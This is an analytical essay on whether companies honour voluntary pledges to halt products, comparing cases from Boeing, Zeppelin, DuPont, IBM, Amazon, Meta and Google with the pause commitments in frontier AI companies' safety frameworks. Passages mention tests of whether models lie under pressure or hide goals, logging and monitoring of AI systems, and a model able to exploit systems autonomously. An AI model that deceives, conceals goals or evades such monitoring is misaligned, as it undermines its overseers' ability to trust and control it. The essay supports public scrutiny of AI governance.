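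The FAA raised the cap to 42 in 2025 and supported an increase to 47 in May 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). It also tested whether Boeing could again approve its own aircraft for delivery. From September 2025, the company and the agency issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA had found similar quality in both sets, and in July 2026 it returned the authority to Boeing. Boeing presumably knew which weeks were its own and could have taken extra care in them. But the trial still gave better evidence than a promise to improve, because it compared Boeing's judgement with the regulator's before the FAA relied on it.

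By late 2026, Boeing's factories were limiting output more than the FAA was. Boeing was struggling to go from 42 aircraft a month to 47 because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Reuters' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026). EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026) reported 367 deliveries in the first nine months, against a goal of 500 for the year. The original cap may not have restricted Boeing much at first. The company delivered 260 MAXs in 2024, or about 22 a month, in a year when a strike closed its factories for weeks.

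The FAA still controls the next stage of Boeing's 737 production expansion. In November 2026 it added a new 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate. Boeing can't deliver aircraft from that line until the agency finishes an audit, as Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle as its 737 North Line comes to life*.

Boeing has not cancelled the MAX despite two crashes, a 20-month grounding and a production cap. The FAA approved the MAX 7 in the third quarter of 2026 and the MAX 10 in October. Boeing (2026) announced that the MAX 10 has an improved version of the sensor system involved in the 2018 and 2019 crashes. The company now has unfilled orders for more than 6,300 airliners, up from just over 5,400 at the end of 2019.

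### Why did Zeppelin passenger flights end?

The closest aviation has come to cancelling a central programme after an accident was with airships. On 6 May 1937 the German airship *Hindenburg*, which was filled with flammable hydrogen, caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, killing 36 people. The older *Graf Zeppelin* was flying back from Brazil at the time, and it never carried paying passengers again after it landed. Airships were central to the Zeppelin company, which had no other aircraft that could take over the service.

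Zeppelin initially treated the halt as a suspension. It continued building a sister ship to the *Hindenburg* and planned to resume passenger flights with helium, which doesn't burn. The United States controlled nearly all of the world's helium. Congress relaxed its export rules in 1937, but after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes blocked the sale to Zeppelin because he feared military use. Zeppelin filled the new ship with hydrogen instead. It made 30 flights in 1938 and 1939, many of them for propaganda, but never carried commercial passengers. The German government had both remaining airships scrapped in 1940.

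Zeppelin's passenger flights stopped in 1937 because of the *Hindenburg* fire. People already knew hydrogen was dangerous, because the British airship R101 had burned after crashing in 1930, killing 48 people. Britain then gave up its airship programme, but Zeppelin carried passengers in hydrogen airships for nearly seven more years. Without the *Hindenburg* fire, it would probably have continued until the war began in 1939.

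The suspension didn't end because Zeppelin couldn't get helium. The company had a clear condition for resuming service but could not meet it without a foreign government's consent. Helium would have removed the risk of a hydrogen fire, but not the other dangers of airships. The US Navy's *Akron* used helium and still crashed in a storm in 1933, killing 73 people.

Competition from aeroplanes can't explain the original halt to the Zeppelin service, because no airline flew passengers across the North Atlantic by aeroplane in 1937. Pan American started doing so in June 1939 with flying boats, which took about a day, compared with two or three for the *Hindenburg*, at a similar fare. This competition is the best explanation for why nobody revived the Zeppelin service after the war.

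## Do companies stop without an accident or an order?

Most of the halts described so far came after deaths or a regulator's order. A pause pledge commits a company to stop earlier, based on its own tests. A few companies have done something similar. DuPont gave up the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Google left a military project after its staff objected. Companies may stop voluntarily mainly when the product is peripheral to their business or they have a replacement, which would explain these cases. If so, the cases are weak evidence that an AI company would stop training its main model.

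### DuPont's 13-year-old promise

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks dangerous ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, responded with a promise much like a pause pledge, which *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019) dates to 1974. *Du Pont*, a critical paper by Greenpeace, quotes a June 1975 newspaper advertisement in which the company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health.

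The pledge set no threshold and left DuPont to judge the evidence. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, argues that DuPont set a very demanding standard. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobby group against them. The company also nearly stopped its research into substitutes after Ronald Reagan's election made regulation unlikely.

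DuPont did have some scientific support for waiting. Reports by the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 cut the predicted ozone loss from over 10% to 2–4% (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). But Linden notes that part of the 1983 report assumed flat production. DuPont kept telling scientists that the market was mature, while output grew by about 7% a year.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Their managers accepted the result, and in September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. A year later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to freeze CFC production and then halve it by 1999.

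On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, turned down a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. On 15 March a scientific panel that included McFarland reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%. McFarland and Steed recommended ending nearly all production, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

### Did DuPont act on evidence or for profit?

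DuPont's managers said they had acted on the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already worked out the business case in 1986. Its main CFCs had earned little since demand for aerosols collapsed in the 1970s. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. Customers wouldn't pay that while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed a rule that also bound its rivals.

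CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the world market at $2.7 billion a year, and DuPont had about a quarter of it, or roughly $675 million. EJnet, an environmental campaign site, gives DuPont's total sales in 1989 as $35.2 billion, so CFCs made up around 2%.

Profit doesn't fully explain DuPont's promise. The substitutes were far from ready. *A Down-to-Earth Job* (Gannes, 1988) describes a promising DuPont solvent that turned out to make male rats sterile, and the leading refrigerant candidate still needed at least five years of safety tests. The treaty had also made CFCs more valuable in the short run by limiting supply. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, the EPA expected the five American producers to gain about $7 billion in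 profits as a result. DuPont could have supported the treaty, sold its shrinking quota at high prices and promised nothing more.

The best evidence for DuPont's account is that the scientific evidence changed in the 20 days between Heckert's refusal and the reversal, while the substitutes and the market hardly did. The panel's findings also made stricter laws more likely, so the two explanations can't be fully separated. Still, DuPont probably acted when it did because of the science, though the economics explain why its managers could agree so quickly.

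The 1988 promise lasted, although it was loose. DuPont gave no firm timetable, and the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that the company hoped to phase out most CFCs by the end of the century if it could develop safe substitutes. DuPont later brought the date forward to 1996 and then to the end of 1994, but Supermarket News reported that it continued through 1995 at the US government's request. By that time the treaty required production to end in 1995, so DuPont never had to keep its promise for long while rivals kept producing CFCs. The original pledge worked much less well. Linden reports that the world produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988.

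DuPont behaved differently over PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. By the 1980s it knew that PFOA had reached drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. In 2016 Nathaniel Rich reported in the *New York Times Magazine* that DuPont had identified a possible replacement by 1993 but decided against switching, because products made with PFOA earned about $1 billion a year in profit. When its supplier, 3M, announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, DuPont began making its own. It phased the chemical out only in the 2010s, under an EPA programme that covered its main competitors too.

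The contrast suggests that having a possible substitute isn't enough to make a company stop. DuPont could expect higher profits from switching away from CFCs, and a treaty was already pushing every producer to switch. Switching from PFOA in 1993 would have put a very profitable business at risk while DuPont's competitors carried on as before.

### Four companies step back from facial recognition

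On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM (2020) told Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its system, Rekognition. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it.

The protests seem to have mattered more than any new evidence. Consumer Reports describes earlier research which found that IBM's software had an error rate of almost 35% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says civil rights groups had been asking Amazon since May 2018 to stop selling Rekognition to governments.

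None of these companies gave up much. IBM had revenue of about $77 billion in 2019, and facial recognition contributed very little of it. Amazon had few police customers. The Independent points out that most police departments bought the technology from less well-known firms. The large companies' departure therefore did little to reduce police use.

Amazon's moratorium was set to last one year, which the company hoped would give Congress time to pass rules. Congress didn't pass any, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", as *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported. Amazon could have resumed police sales when the year ended, though extending the halt cost it little. ACLU (2021) argued that the threats from police use were the same as a year before.

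Both promises were loosely worded. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* (2020) relays a report that IBM would continue to support existing clients. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million to build Britain's Home Office a biometric system that would match fingerprints first and faces later. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance. That reading is defensible, but few people who saw the 2020 headlines would have expected the contract.

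Amazon's moratorium covered only police use of face matching. In early 2024 a US Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Rekognition to find weapons, nudity and other items in images. This did not necessarily break the moratorium. In December 2025 Amazon's Ring doorbells began recognising familiar faces for American customers who turned the feature on.

Facebook had much more facial recognition data than either company. In November 2021, just after renaming itself Meta, it said it would shut down the system that recognised users in photos and delete more than a billion people's face templates, which are numerical descriptions that software uses to compare faces. Meta cited public concern and unclear regulation. It had just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting such data. No one had ordered the shutdown, but Meta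 was facing large legal costs for a feature that earned nothing directly, and users could still tag their friends by hand.

Deleting templates is more convincing than promising not to use them, but Meta kept the underlying software and users' photos, so it could make new templates. In October 2024 it began testing facial recognition again, to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. These uses were narrower than the old system, and ordinary users had to opt in to account recovery. The press reported in 2025 that Meta was also working on recognising people through its smart glasses, which would be much closer to what its critics had feared in 2021.

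### Google, the Pentagon and China

At Google the pressure came from employees. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When news of the contract spread in early 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance technology that violated "internationally accepted norms", but still allowed other military work.

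Maven was a tiny contract for Google. The company told employees it was worth about $9 million, though leaked emails mentioned hopes of $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was about 0.2% of the $111 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, took in during 2017. The new principles soon had a larger potential cost. In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with them. But Google also said that it lacked some of the required government certifications, and Amazon was the favourite to win.

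Google kept the ban on weapons and surveillance for less than seven years. In February 2025 it removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Two executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. The revised policy still referred to human rights and international law. By December 2025 the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini model to its staff through a new AI platform.

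The ban had become much more expensive to keep. Google's cloud revenue grew from about $6 billion in 2018 to $43 billion in 2024, and governments were becoming important customers for AI. Rivals such as Microsoft and Amazon had no equivalent ban. Staff also had less influence. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. A product that is peripheral when a company makes a promise about it can therefore become important within a few years.

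Project Dragonfly, Google's censored search app for China, turned out differently. Google had largely left the Chinese search market in 2010 after refusing to keep censoring its results, but in 2017 it secretly started building the app, which would block topics such as human rights and protest. *The Intercept* revealed the project in August 2018, and about 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more say over the ethics of their work. Human rights groups and American politicians, including Vice President Mike Pence, also called on Google to stop. According to *The Intercept*, Google's privacy team then objected that engineers had used data from Chinese searches without its review, and the engineers lost access to data they needed. In July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had terminated the project. Google has not launched a censored search service in China since.

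### Does the hypothesis hold?

| What the company gave up | Importance to the company | Replacement | Main outside pressure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont: CFCs | About 2% of sales | In development, at higher prices | Treaty and likely new laws | Ended production in developed countries |
| IBM: general-purpose facial recognition | Very small | None needed | Protests | Took on a narrower government contract |
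| Amazon: police use of face matching | Very small | Other customers | Protests and campaigns | Extended the halt indefinitely |
| Meta: recognising users in photos | No direct revenue | Tagging by hand | Lawsuits | Returned for narrower uses |
| Google: AI for weapons and some surveillance | Small in 2018, larger later | Other cloud customers | Press coverage of staff protests | Dropped the ban in 2025 |
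| Google: censored search in China | No revenue yet, large potential | None | Politicians and human rights groups | Has not returned |

The evidence mostly supports the hypothesis. None of these products passed the three tests for a strategically central programme when the company stopped. Every company also acted under outside pressure, so "voluntary" overstates how freely they chose to stop.

Dragonfly fits worst because it was neither obviously peripheral nor replaceable. China had around 800 million internet users, and Google had no other way to offer them a search engine. The cancellation has also lasted longer than Google's promises about weapons. But Google was giving up revenue it hoped for, not an existing business, and it would have needed permission from the Chinese government, which it never received. The staff protests quite possibly ended a project that could not have launched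 anyway.

A counterexample would be a central, profitable product that a company gave up on its own judgement, with no accident, order or outside campaign. Merck's painkiller Vioxx comes fairly close, since no regulator ordered the withdrawal, but a trial had already linked the drug to heart attacks and strokes. Torcetrapib was more central to Pfizer than Vioxx was to Merck, but it had lost its commercial value by the time Pfizer cancelled it. In 1985 Intel decided to leave the memory chip business, on which its founders had built the company, but the chips were losing money and Intel could concentrate on microprocessors.

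The best candidate is a much smaller company, Chouinard Equipment, whose founder Yvon Chouinard also started the clothing company Patagonia. In the early 1970s it was the largest American supplier of climbing hardware. Its main product was the piton, a steel spike that climbers hammered into cracks. By a commonly quoted figure, pitons made up about 70% of its sales. Chouinard and his partner Tom Frost saw that repeated hammering was ruining popular routes, and in 1972 they decided to phase pitons out, although no regulator or lawsuit forced them to.

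This is strong evidence against the idea that companies give up only peripheral products, but it supports the other half of the hypothesis. Chouinard Equipment had a replacement, aluminium wedges that climbers could place and remove by hand, and its 1972 catalogue included a long essay on how to use them. Within months the wedges were selling faster than the company could make them. Chouinard and Frost owned the business, so they had no outside shareholders to persuade, and as climbers they could see the damage for themselves.

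Other counterexamples may exist among projects that companies quietly abandoned before launch. Withdrawing a profitable product that customers depended on would be much harder to hide, so the lack of a well-known case in which a large company did that without a replacement is fairly good evidence that it is rare.

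## What have AI companies promised about pausing?

Most AI companies' pause pledges specify what would trigger a halt, unlike DuPont's promise about CFCs. But as with DuPont, the company usually judges the evidence itself, and it can rewrite the pledge. Several companies have reserved the right to do less if their rivals are careless. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, gave up its general promise to pause.

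### The Seoul commitments

The broadest pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to continue developing a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

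Read literally, this commitment covers training as well as release and makes no exception for what rivals do. It is also easy to keep, because each company judges its own models against thresholds it sets itself, and it can set them high enough that it never has to stop. The commitments are voluntary and include no procedure for checking compliance, so their main effect was to get companies to write their own frameworks.

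### OpenAI's pledge

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. An internal group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are adequate.

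*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a new clause under which OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than that developer.

The strictest part of the pledge first applied in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this two weeks later. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

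On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was therefore revising its strictest rule when a model was about to trigger it.

The new rule could turn out to be stricter than the existing framework, which lets work continue unless somebody finds a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

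Two other OpenAI texts bear on pausing. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has its own amendment procedure. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes safety standards that all developers would share, including limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is a proposal to other companies and governments rather than a promise by OpenAI to stop.

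### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that these three companies published in 2025 differ mainly in what they promise to stop:

| Company and date | Trigger | What stops | What lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level", such as meaningful help with a biological weapon | Release and, for some risks, large-scale internal use. Development "may" stop too | A governance body inside the company accepts a written case that the safeguards are adequate |
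| Meta, February 2025 | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Development. At a lower level of risk, only release | Safeguards bring the risk down far enough |
| xAI, August 2025 | A model exceeds a limit on a test, such as answering at least one in 20 restricted questions about weapons | Release | The model scores below the limit |

xAI's pledge is the easiest for an outsider to check, because it gives numbers. But a precise limit can still be a lenient one. xAI's limit for dishonesty was a rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model could lie in nearly half the cases and still pass.

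Google DeepMind's much looser wording commits it to very little. If available safeguards weren't enough, its response "may involve" putting development on hold. It also described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they would do society little good if only one company adopted them.

Meta had no explicit competitor clause, but the word "uniquely" could have the same effect. If a rival has already released a model that helps someone carry out the same attack, Meta's model arguably no longer enables it uniquely, so the trigger would not apply even though the model is just as dangerous.

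In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company had a clear policy of pausing development when it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. No company scored above 50% on that criterion, and eight scored 25% or less. METR had found some condition for halting development in eight frameworks, so most companies that mentioned halting did so vaguely. The scores depend on the assessors' judgement of what makes a good policy. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which would probably have lowered its score on this criterion.

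### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the policy's central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

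Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under the policy, if the safeguards were late, Anthropic would first try temporary measures. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights. It would also pause any training run that produced an equally capable model before stronger security was ready. This was similar to a clinical hold that Anthropic would impose on itself.

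Anthropic had already widened the exception. From October 2024, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent protection. It promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

Anthropic also loosened some of its requirements as they became relevant. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, saying this added needless complexity. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The company also keeps a record of its lapses (Anthropic, 2026). In one case it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and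 it responded by extending the interval to six months.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good. It argued, for example, that the weapons threat it was guarding against was more likely to come from users tricking the model than from an employee stealing it. Still, a restart condition constrains a company less if the company can relax it a week before having to meet it.

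### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced a single set of requirements with two lists. The first list contains measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. The second contains measures it thinks every frontier developer should take, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

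The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all its critical development work, search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and test its models for hidden goals. Its recommendations for the industry are about results. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that well-funded attackers can't steal or misuse the model, that even its own chief executive can't get round the controls, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic could carry out all its plans and still be unable to make that argument. Its old policy required a pause if safeguards were inadequate, whereas the new one requires it to publish its assessment of the risk and explain why it is continuing.

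The rewrite changed much less for some dangers. Anthropic said it would keep or improve its protections against people with basic scientific training using its models to make known biological or chemical weapons. It also said it expected to keep meeting its own industry standard for this danger.

Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let each company define its own thresholds, and that it may define them by how much danger its models add to what others are already causing. But the Seoul promise would then have no force when several companies are all taking intolerable risks.

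### What remains in the appendix on competitors

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause in an appendix. It applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Whether Anthropic must delay one depends on how its rivals are doing, as set out in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026:

| Anthropic's evidence about rivals | Must it delay? | What ends the delay |
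|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, as long as needed | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or the loss of its lead |
| Strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make a strong safety argument | Yes, as long as needed | Matching or exceeding its rivals' overall safety |
| At least one rival is close and can't make such an argument | No | – |
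| Unclear | No, but Anthropic promises to use its best judgement | – |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a rival adopts, if the cost would be similar. It would not necessarily delay anything while doing so.

This leaves out the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. The standard of evidence also favours continuing, because if Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, neither of the first two rows applies. When Anthropic is ahead, its duty to delay ends if a rival catches up, whereas no regulator would let a grounded airliner fly again because a competitor had built one with the same fault.

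In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made explicit that the company can pause even when the appendix doesn't require it, and added that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Any company already has that freedom, so outsiders learn something about Anthropic's intentions but get no commitment they can hold it to.

### A threshold that moved, and then a threshold met

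The trigger for the appendix has been difficult to define. In version 3.0, it was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Version 3.1 added a second way to meet it, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. It also explained with an example what doubling the pace meant. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, AI development becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times more effective. Two such years would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective, so a company that achieved an 81-fold gain in one year would have doubled the pace.

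Version 3.4 narrowed the trigger. It excludes cases where AI tools enormously speed up research but other sources of progress decline, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic made this change because it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a reasonable aim, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross when the company was close to it.

METR reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August risk report, with access to the unredacted text, and its review provides the evidence for how close Anthropic came to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts the disagreement between the two. Anthropic said publicly that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July.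 Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out. Judging by expectations also makes sense, because the research behind a faster trend happens before the trend shows up in test results. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts because it has not published them.

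Meeting the threshold probably doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. For that, Anthropic would also need either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will can show its models are safe. The first is hard to imagine, given that OpenAI was describing "rapid progress in our internal research" in August, and the second would be about as hard to get. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

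### Roadmaps and risk reports

Version 3.0 replaced the general promise to pause with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets dated goals for security, safeguards and other safety work. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade openly, "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't achieve it.

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. The roadmap of 19 October includes another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according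 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Goals like these may well produce more safety work than a distant threat of pausing. But Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one, so a roadmap lacks the conditions for stopping and restarting that a pause pledge has.

Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report that describes the remaining danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its case on a chain of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low. An expert can challenge these claims one at a time, which is harder to do when a company says only that a model passed its tests.

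The approval rules for these reports also make it slightly harder for Anthropic to blame competitors. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to represent the company's public mission) must both approve it. Otherwise, approval by the chief executive and one designated officer is enough.

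Anthropic's board can also amend the whole policy after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was that a careful company might increase the danger by stopping while others carry on. The argument has four premises:

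1. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers, not each one's share.
2. If a careful company pauses, less careful ones will keep going.
3. The company that pauses will lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others.
4. That loss will add more danger than the pause removes.

The claim about total risk is right, but one company's share still matters. If four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If one company pauses and the other three carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The pause would backfire only if it made the other three more dangerous, raising each one's risk from 5% to more than 6.6%.

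The argument is stronger if the company that stops was unusually safe. If its own risk was only 1%, the total risk starts at 15.1%, and the pause backfires once the others' risk rises above 5.3%. Anthropic presumably sees itself as unusually safe. But a pause pledge applies when a company can't show that its model is safe, and then the company has lost its best reason for assuming its own risk is low.

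If one company paused, its rivals would plausibly keep going, but they might go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends leading the field because a leader can pull others towards better safety practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds the field up. If so, the field should slow somewhat when a leader falls behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that this is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. But rivals who picked up a paused company's customers would have more money to spend on their next models. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger.

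How much influence the company would lose depends on how long it stops. It would keep its researchers, its existing models and the revenue from them. In November, Anthropic itself announced a six-week delay, which it may extend (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), so it evidently believes it can withstand a short pause. A two-year pause might reduce its influence more, because safety research on the most capable models requires access to them. Amodei adds that a company that is behind can still influence others to do better, though less powerfully.

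To establish the last premise, a company has to compare these effects, and it has a great deal to gain from one answer. Any company can also believe that it is the careful one. If every developer reasons this way, none pauses, including those that are wrong about being careful.

The argument works well against an unconditional promise to stop for as long as it takes. It is much weaker against a promise to stop for a few months, or to stop unless the board publicly finds that a specific rival is about to do something worse. Anthropic had a clause like this last one before version 3.0, when it would pause by default and a careless rival could justify an exception. It now continues by default and promises to pause only if it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic made this change while acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

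### Had Anthropic promised more than it wrote?

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the rewrite. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had become less willing to regulate AI. The strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the best-funded state hackers, might be impossible for one company without government help. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

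These are good reasons to think Anthropic would eventually have broken or rewritten the old promise. If so, changing the policy in advance was more honest than waiting until a model reached the threshold. But a pause pledge is supposed to matter exactly when a company has difficulty meeting a safety requirement.

Critics say that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding, and there is some evidence for this. When Anthropic announced the first version in 2023, it said the policy required it to pause training if safety fell behind. A month later Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, published a defence of such policies titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Someone who joined Anthropic, or argued against a government-imposed pause, because of such statements had reason to feel misled in 2026.

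In Anthropic's defence, every version of its policy allowed for amendments, and since 2024 the company had warned in the text that it might lower its safeguards if rivals were reckless. A careful reader could have known that Anthropic could withdraw the promise. Most people don't read company policies that carefully, though, and Anthropic benefited from the impression that its promise was firmer. The critics are probably right about what the company led people to expect, though not about what it had formally promised.

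In the same *Time* article, Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry, that without thresholds that force a decision, the danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Risk reports could give some warning, but somebody still has to decide that a particular report is bad enough to justify a pause.

Anthropic's leaders have since become more worried about speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published by the chief executive seven months after version 3.0, argues for pacing. In his second essay, Amodei rejected pausing but said that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a kind of pause pledge, and it has no competitor clause. It depends on the company's leaders changing their minds about whether they can build AI safely, and they have the most reason not to.

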